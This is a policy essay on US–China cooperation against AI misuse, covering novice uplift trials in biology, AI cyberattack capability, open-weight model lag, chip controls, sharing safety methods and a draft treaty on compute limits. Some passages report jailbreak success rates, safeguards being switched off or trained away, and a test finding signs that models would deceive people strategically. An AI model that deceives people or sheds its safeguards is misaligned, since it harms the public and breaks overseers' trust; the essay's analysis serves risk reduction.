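According to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That result did not show whether a novice could use such advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

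For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks.

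AI may still have helped. One more success in the AI group would have made the two counts equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells and instruments better by watching than by reading.

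*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the tasks probably explain the difference. AI helped novices much more with knowledge than with manual skill.

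The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also found a large effect on written plans. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as probability. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent in the AI group, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

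Transformer also reported that novices in UK AISI's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This result is less reassuring than the trial by Hong and colleagues, but UK AISI said it would publish more of this work later, so the two are hard to compare. In trials cited by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found that its models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

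The danger from complete novices therefore looked modest in 2025, at least in laboratory work. A terrorist would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial's participants did not. But the models have improved since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also note that experts can judge and use a model's advice better than novices can. A trained biologist with bad intentions may therefore gain more from AI than an amateur would.

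Safeguards offer only partial protection. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, although one of two models released six months apart took its experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. Common rules like those Chan wants could make misuse slower and harder, but they would not prevent it.

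### How much AI helps with cyberattacks

The evidence is more worrying for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Newer models then exceeded that trend.

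In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point in the effort to restart official talks between the United States and China.

Less restricted models are also improving. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards, reported on tests it ran with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence of the risk to a small, poorly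 protected company than of the risk to a bank with a security team. The best American models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, though the testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards.

### What nuclear suppliers could withhold

The nuclear powers faced a similar problem with materials and equipment. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union joined other exporters in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common conditions for nuclear sales to other countries. Few countries could make the most sensitive goods, and a buyer who could not get enriched uranium from one supplier had no way to copy another supplier's stock.

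Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese contributor to the Brookings–Tsinghua essays, describes three pillars that kept nuclear weapons from non-state groups. Suppliers controlled critical materials and technology. States took responsibility for the companies and people on their territory. And the major powers agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng argues that this system cannot simply be applied to AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy.

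Control of materials is the weakest part of the comparison, because a company has nothing left to withhold once its model's weights are public. The comparison works better for biology than for cyberattacks, because making a pathogen still requires physical supplies, while a cyberattack requires little more than a computer and an internet connection. Governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, whatever advice a customer got from a chatbot.

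State responsibility is easier to apply to AI, since few companies can build frontier models and most of them answer to the US or Chinese government. Both governments could also jointly condemn AI-assisted terrorism without giving up much. Zheng recommends that they focus on the most catastrophic uses rather than try to keep the technology as a whole from non-state groups. He also wants them to take any agreement to the United Nations, because criminals could otherwise turn to models from a third country.

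### How far open-weight models lag behind

Copying matters most when developers publish a model's weights. As UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, a company that keeps the weights private can monitor and ban users, repair the model's safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

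UK AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding which older closed model an open model matches in performance. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier on individual cyber tasks, and a closed model released nearly seven months earlier in simulated attacks on whole networks. Figueiredo (2026) reports a similar estimate from Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

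| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Cyber, open models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | General performance, using outside data | 4–8 months |
| Figueiredo, June 2026 | Strait's estimate for leading open models | Perhaps 5–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

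All four estimates come from one institute, and the lag may differ in biology. UK AISI also cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the jump in ability that Mythos brought in April 2026. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the most capable American models, getting an average of 17 steps into the simulated network attack, compared with their 28.5. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found a clear advantage for closed models in the hardest tests, although Kimi K3 solved tasks in a set that no publicly tested model had solved by the end of 2025.

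Withholding a model gives defenders time but not lasting safety. If the best closed model in January could help someone break into a hospital's computer systems, an open model with similar skills might appear between May and August. The hospital's suppliers would have until then to find and repair the weaknesses, ideally with the closed model's help.

A longer delay would require agreement on what developers may publish, and neither government seems ready for that. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press China on open models. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see such pressure as a hidden attempt to make them less competitive. Washington also encourages American companies to publish open models, so it would be demanding a restriction it does not impose at home.

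A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the United States require cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed American safety tests before hosting them. This could make dangerous models harder for casual users to find, but a determined group could still download one from a site abroad or pass copies around privately. China might also see the tests as a trade barrier unless American models had to pass them too.

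### Protecting model weights from theft

A company that keeps its model weights private has to guard them against intruders and its own staff. To do this, it would let very few employees copy the files and require a second person to approve any transfer. It would also encrypt the weights in storage, vet staff and suppliers, and keep records that an intruder could not alter. It could limit how fast data leaves its servers as well.

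Limiting how fast data can leave a company's servers gives the company more time to notice a thief copying its model. If the model takes up one terabyte, copying it would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but nearly four months at 0.1 megabytes a second. Because text takes up little space, even the slower connection could carry about 16 answers of a thousand words every second. A service with millions of users would need many such connections, and the company would have to watch all of them in case a thief copied a different part of the model through each.

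Protecting a model's files from theft does not stop a competitor from learning from its answers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of "distilling" an Anthropic model, which means using its answers to train another model. The accusation may or may not be correct, but a company that wants to prevent distillation has to look for customers who send large numbers of systematic questions.

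The United States and China each have a reason to want the other's AI laboratories to be secure against criminals. A gang that stole an unreleased model from a Chinese company could use it against American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones, and the US government might mistake the attack for the Chinese government's work. A theft from an American company would create the same danger for China.

But each state might also want a copy of the other's best models, and defences against gangs also hinder spy agencies. Washington has less to gain from better security in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies publish some of their models, which nobody then needs to steal. Its main interest is in protecting the models that Chinese companies have not yet released or keep for themselves.

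The two governments could help each other without letting foreign experts into their laboratories, where joint work might expose secrets. Each could set a security standard for its own companies and warn the other about gangs that target AI developers. Warnings about criminal groups are less sensitive than descriptions of a company's defences, so they may be a sensible place to start.

### The dispute over chips

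The United States and its allies limit China's own access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, whereas nuclear suppliers restricted what third countries could buy. Hass and Chan add that Washington discourages other countries from relying on AI chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company. The controls allow some exceptions. In December 2025, the American company AMD said it had licences to send certain chips to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15 per cent on the shipments, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

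The American case for chip export controls is that frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips and that China would use the resulting AI for military as well as civilian purposes. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls to preserve the largest possible lead and says they need not prevent cooperation on safety. Controls may also help against misuse, because the open-weight models that worry UK AISI are Chinese. If a chip shortage slowed their developers, defenders would have more time before dangerous capabilities became public.

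China argues that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Restricted chips can also serve a hospital or a university, and restricting a whole country does little to stop a terrorist who rents a model online. China's foreign ministry has urged Washington to keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded". An essay published by Tsinghua CISS warns against viewing every aspect of AI governance in terms of technological containment. Beijing can also point to McGuire's hope, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, that AI safety talks would lead to agreements placing some constraints on China's AI development, though he also wanted modest constraints on the United States.

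The chip controls look weak as a measure against terrorists. The lag that UK AISI measured narrowed while the controls were in force, though it might have narrowed faster without them. The controls may do more to preserve the American lead, but that serves competition with China rather than non-proliferation.

Access to models raises the same problem. Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none were from China and that the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

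Without access to Mythos, China has less chance to prepare for criminals who may soon have similar tools. But access could also help Chinese intelligence services find weaknesses in American systems. Chinese users get some protection even without the model, because when a software maker fixes a weakness that Mythos found, they can usually install the fix too if they use the same software.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks on AI risk. Negotiators seem to have followed this advice on chips in September 2026. The Hungarian report *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (Infostart, 2026) cites Reuters as saying they did not discuss export controls. But Radio China reported that China had objected to American restrictions at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024. Chan expected Xi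 to seek a "floor" under the competition to keep it from becoming a broader effort to contain China. Washington could offer a limited assurance that it would not use information from talks on misuse to design new chip controls. In return, Beijing would have to discuss misuse without demanding that Washington lift existing controls.

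## Sharing safety methods with a rival

Keeping terrorists away from dangerous AI may require rivals to do more than exchange assurances. If Chinese models have weak safeguards, the United States has a reason to show Chinese developers how to build better ones, but also a reason to keep its best methods secret. American officials faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when they explained to the Soviet Union how to lock a nuclear weapon so that nobody could use it without permission. That help was narrower than the comparison with AI suggests, though supporters of AI cooperation often cite the case.

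### The lock and what Washington shared

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The people who guard or carry the weapon cannot arm it without a code, which higher authorities keep until they order its use. According to a history on Columbia University's website, the earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Some blocked the space where a firing component had to go, and others interrupted an electrical circuit. Later models took six-digit codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries.

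The limit on wrong entries adds more protection than the longer code. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours. If a six-digit lock shut down after five wrong entries, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be 5 in a million, however long he had.

A thief might also try to wire around the lock. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California developed a design that would disable the weapon if anyone tampered with it, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked.

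The United States first wanted these locks because of its allies. American inspectors in Germany and Turkey had seen aircraft on alert with American nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, guarded by a single young American with a carbine. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President John F. Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces. But in 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had none.

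In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives a good short account of the sharing, relying on a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding in the *European Journal of International Relations*. Both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Livermore had not yet proved its tamper-resistant design at the start of the decade, and how modern PALs use codes is still secret.

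The United States had good reason to describe its locks against unauthorized nuclear use to the Soviet Union, because a Soviet missile launched by a rebellious officer would have done as much damage as one launched on Moscow's orders. The locks did not make Soviet warheads more powerful or accurate, so the United States gave up little by describing them.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) instead emphasises the role of earlier contact between American and Soviet experts, and argues that a lack of such contact later hindered sharing PALs with China and Pakistan. That may be right about China and Pakistan, but it is less convincing for the Soviet Union, because the sharing came so early. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline only in 1963 and signed their main arms control treaties after that. The simplicity of the lock probably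 mattered more, and many AI safety methods are much harder to separate from the technology they protect.

### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers mostly from universities and policy institutes, set out four ways in which joint work on AI safety could harm a country that takes part:

- Global progress in dangerous capabilities: the research makes AI systems everywhere more powerful, including at things nobody wants them to do.
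- A relative gain for the rival: the country that is behind learns more than the leader does, and the gap narrows.
- Exposure of other secrets: the work touches on sensitive matters outside AI. To estimate what damage an AI system could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- An opening for sabotage: a partner hides a flaw in a shared tool, or misuses computers that the other side provided for the project.

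They then apply these risks to four areas of research, and find verification mechanisms and protocols less difficult than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification mechanisms let one party check another's claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Measuring computing power does not reveal how to train a better model. The parties can also limit the check to agreed facts, much as the Open Skies Treaty limits the resolution of the sensors that foreign aircraft may use to photograph a country's territory. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its security works, and a partner who helped design the checking tool might hide a flaw in it in order to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. However, the field is immature, and methods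 for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification do not yet work for language models.

Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to write them. The danger is that governments and companies use international standards to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies pushed through a UN agency and that China then enforced on foreign firms. They regard this as an exception, but it may be a larger problem for AI, because Chinese standards for AI *anquan* put political content at the top of their list of risks.

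Infrastructure means the shared hardware and software that safety researchers use. A computing cluster is the riskiest to share, since a partner could tamper with it or use it to develop something harmful, while software for running tests is much safer. An international network of AI safety institutes has already used two such programs in a trial, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). The unfavourable verdict on infrastructure therefore applies mainly to computers.

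Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testers have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, and what they learn can be valuable even though a test does not by itself improve the model. For example, language models did much better on many tasks when researchers told them to "think step by step", and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A developer who wants a dangerous ability can also use a test for it to measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

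These judgments rest on argument, not on measured results of past cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues also left the benefits of each area to later research, so the safest area to share may not be the most useful one. For example, a common definition of an incident might pose no risk to either country but prevent no disasters, while a riskier exchange about evaluations could reveal a danger that one side had missed.

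### A shared procedure and a joint test

Suppose the United States and China both want to know whether new models could help someone make a pathogen. They could agree on a procedure and each test their own models, or they could test a model together.

Under the shared procedure, people who did not build the model test it before release, once with its safeguards on and once with them off. They ask the model every question a fixed number of times, biologists grade the answers, and the testers report the result in a common format. Each country writes its own questions and keeps them secret.

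The fixed number of attempts shows how much a procedure can achieve without containing anything secret. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous question 95 per cent of the time and answer it the other 5 per cent.

| Times the tester asks | Chance of missing the problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 60 | 5% |

A tester who asks the model once will probably miss the fault and call the model safe, while one who asks 60 times will almost certainly find it. If American testers asked 60 times and Chinese testers asked once, the two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Agreeing to ask 60 times would make both countries' tests better and easier to compare.

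The procedure largely avoids all four risks. A rule about repetition does not make a model more capable, and it gives China no special advantage because Chinese researchers know the same statistics. It reveals nothing about biology and gives neither side access to the other's systems. Its weakness is that a government could falsely claim to follow it.

In a joint test, American and Chinese experts would question an unreleased American model together. To learn anything useful, they would have to ask about the steps where people usually fail without help, so the list of questions would show a would-be attacker what to work on. The answer key would be even more dangerous. Chinese testers would learn how capable the model is before its release and which techniques the Americans use to get the most out of it. They might also use their access to collect answers for training a Chinese model. The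 Americans would learn something about China's own research from the questions that Chinese biologists chose.

The United States would get less from such a test than China would. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers can examine it at home with their own secret questions. Chinese testers can't do this with a closed American model, at least not with the safeguards off.

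As a compromise, each country could test its own models and tell the other only whether a model passed an agreed threshold, though the other would have to take the answer on trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private. These might eventually let one country run its questions on the other's model without either side revealing its secrets. This is still research, so governments should not rely on it yet.

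### What two governments could exchange

The Straits Times quotes Bessent as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices" for testing models before release, which could mean almost anything between these two cases. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay copied on QOSHE, offers a useful dividing line by proposing that the two countries discuss how to look for risks but keep what they find to themselves.

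Officials could discuss how to organise red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weak points, and how to use other AI models as attackers, but they would not describe the particular tricks that worked. They could compare the safety rules and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials used in laboratory studies, where people carry out real experiments with an AI system's help. Under the essay's proposal, they could also discuss safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but not methods that depend on the model's inner workings.

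The table applies this dividing line, together with the work of Bucknall and colleagues, to the subjects that are most likely to come up.

| Subject | Could pass between the two sides | Should stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Number of attempts, independence of testers, form of the report | Questions and answers about weapons; tricks for getting the best performance |
| Incidents | Common categories and reporting forms | How to repeat an attack that still works |
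| Protection of models | A general security standard | The weights; details of a company's defences |
| Verification | Publicly developed tools for checking claims | Chip designs and data-centre security |

The hardest decision is whether to share known weaknesses. If American testers found a phrase that made several companies' models drop their safeguards, Chinese developers would need to know about it to protect their users. But Chinese intelligence services could use the phrase against American models until those models were repaired. Software companies face a similar problem, and they repair a fault before describing it in public. The two governments could do the same, with a time limit on disclosure so that neither side could use an unfinished repair as an excuse to withhold the information. This would not help with models whose weights have been published, because the developer can't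 repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

RAND would set a stricter limit on sharing. It considers avoiding technical subjects safer, and would concentrate on risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning agreed levels of dangerous ability or behaviour that call for greater concern. It also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. At the beginning of 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how to design such a system. Beijing would give up little by sharing information about which reports proved useful.

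RAND's caution makes sense for weapons-related tests but seems excessive for filters and testing procedures. US government research cited in the essay on QOSHE found that common methods of getting around safeguards got harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. The figures come from a rival government and concern older models. But if a similar gap persists, people in the United States are exposed to it, because they can download Chinese open-weight models. Filters would help mainly with services Chinese companies run on their own servers.

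### Scientific contact so far

American and Chinese researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, and has remained so since. Most American papers in the field, however, have no foreign co-author. Most AI safety papers are public, so much of the research reaches both countries without any agreement.

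The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who issue joint statements. At their meeting in Venice, the scientists identified verification as a possible area of cooperation, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues examined it. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for red lines that countries could verify. Statements like these show governments where experts agree, but they do not commit anyone to run a test or share a result.

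The International AI Safety Report, written by a group of scientists, appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version. The report reviews existing research, so it gives officials from both countries a common description of the risks without requiring either to share secrets.

Joint testing has gone furthest between allies. The British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024, which required access that rivals would hesitate to give each other. China is not a member of the network of institutes that ran a trial with the testing tools Inspect and Project Moonshot.

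Chinese institutes run comparable tests on their own. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of risk. It found biological and chemical dangers in most of them and signs that several would deceive people strategically. According to the essay on QOSHE, leading American developers have made similar observations. Researchers in both countries thus noticed the same problems without exchanging test questions, which is encouraging for parallel testing and weakens the case for taking the risks of a joint test.

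Nuclear security offers a sobering comparison. In the mid-2010s China and the United States jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing for protecting nuclear materials. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since halted official contact. Experts from the two countries have held their own dialogue since 2018, including a meeting at the centre in July 2026, but this has not brought the governments back to official talks.

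The essay on QOSHE blames the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. The mismatch may have been less complete, since China's science ministry was among the supporting agencies. Still, a discussion of how often to repeat a test would go badly if only one side had experience running tests. The essay recommends inviting researchers who are close to government but outside it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. It also suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute talk to each side separately when relations are bad.

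### Whether safety research helps a rival catch up

The main objection to sharing safety methods is that work on safety often makes AI more capable. RAND gives three examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful, and it works just as well for teaching Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

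Bucknall and colleagues accept that safety methods can have this effect, but reply that the risk differs between areas of cooperation. RAND's three cases support this, since none is a reporting form or a rule about repeating tests. Refusing all cooperation would therefore block safe exchanges along with dangerous ones.

Some supporters of sharing also argue that China's researchers will discover the same methods anyway. RAND partly agrees but replies that even a lead of a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to keep a new interpretability discovery secret, but a poor one for withholding human feedback training, which researchers published years ago and Chinese companies already use.

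A second version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that safety methods can lead a rival to take more risks. RAND warns that an AI system which seems more reliable will be used in more dangerous jobs. The PAL had this effect. The American armed forces resisted the locks for a long time, but eventually accepted them because locks let them spread their weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. American officials later decided against sharing PALs with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

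If a new safety method halves the chance that a military AI system causes an accident, but the armed forces then deploy three times as many systems, the expected number of accidents rises by half. With that many systems, the method would have to cut the chance of an accident by more than two-thirds to reduce the expected number. RAND concedes that non-technical cooperation could have the same effect, so choosing a subject that looks harmless does not fully remove the problem.

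The effect of sharing safety methods depends on whether safety concerns are holding back the rival's deployment. CSET's warning about helping a competitor deploy military AI applies where commanders would otherwise keep an unreliable system out of service. Chinese companies, however, already offer chatbots to the public, so training those chatbots to refuse requests for help with a pathogen would probably not put many more into use. The companies would gain some business, because present safeguards also turn away legitimate scientists, who would find a product with a better filter more attractive. For the United States, that disadvantage is small compared with the benefit if the same filter stops someone from making a pathogen that could reach American cities.

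## A treaty with verified limits on AI development

Shared filters and testing procedures would still leave each country free to build the most powerful models it can. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts AI development below its present frontier, possibly for decades. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and fear that the present race could end in human extinction. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but the draft has exact limits and deadlines, so it shows in detail what the most demanding kind of cooperation would involve.

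They define "superintelligence" as an AI system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is far narrower than the Trump administration's definition.

### What the draft would require

In Article I, the parties promise not to build superintelligence or permit work that brings it materially closer. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so Article IV limits the computation used in training. The limit is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic.

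| Calculation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the 10²⁴ limit allows. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate of 66 times the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5. People could keep using existing models, but developers would have to train new ones on a much smaller scale. The coalition's technical body could grant exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

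For a training run that needs approval, the developer would show its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors on site, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a mid-sized model, and an American official could do the same in China.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities it has declared to the coalition. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could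 write it off and secretly repair it. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and watch how operators use them. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. They don't restrict research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, which they consider few enough to keep track of. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The rules would also face legal trouble in the United States. Since 1946, American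 law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional for private citizens.

Under Article X, the United States and China would separately verify compliance, using their own intelligence services. The coalition's technical body would pass everything it learned to both, unfiltered, so neither would have to rely on the other's conclusions. A country could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours, and each country would be subject to at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

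This article has a serious flaw because it would let China veto an inspection of a site in China. The coalition's Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

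Requiring consensus also weakens the response to breaches. Under Article XI, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions, but an accused council member could block all of these measures. The other side would have to act alone under Article XII, which permits sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A party may leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large groups of chips or make them unusable.

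Russia would initially have no seat on the council. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to new AI chips, which would give Russia a reason to join, but it might resent having less say than China.

### What the draft takes from nuclear treaties

The preamble follows that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which begins with the devastation of nuclear war and then promises all members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. The draft likewise offers AI chips to countries that accept supervision. Like the NPT, it lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country".

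The draft's wording on "national technical means" comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These means are the satellites and other remote sensors that countries use to watch each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's, and the draft repeats that promise and forbids deliberate concealment. But it also adds "cyber" to the list of technical means. On a literal reading, an American company might break the new treaty by shutting out a Chinese hacker who was checking its compliance, which neither government is likely to accept.

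Nuclear treaties also offer precedents for inspections on the ground. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could keep watch outside a former missile factory for up to 13 years and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. They did not have to enter the factory. Under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides exchanged site diagrams and data from missile flight tests, and made hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

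Inspectors verifying limits on AI development would need to know what the chips inside a data centre are doing, because the building looks much the same from outside whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Missile inspectors, by contrast, could learn what they needed from the size of a vehicle.

### From sixteen chips to the training limit

A group of 16 H100s is just small enough to avoid registration. The draft's figures can be used to calculate how long it would need to reach the training limit.

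An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in FP8, a number format that trades precision for speed. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their top speed, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. At a quarter of their top speed, they would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

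The limit on further training is less well protected. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so a group with $500,000 could download an open-weight model and retrain it past the limit without owning enough chips to have to register them.

Larger groups are faster but easier to find. The table extends the calculation and adds a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for comparison. The last column gives the judgment of Scher and colleagues.

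| Number of H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |

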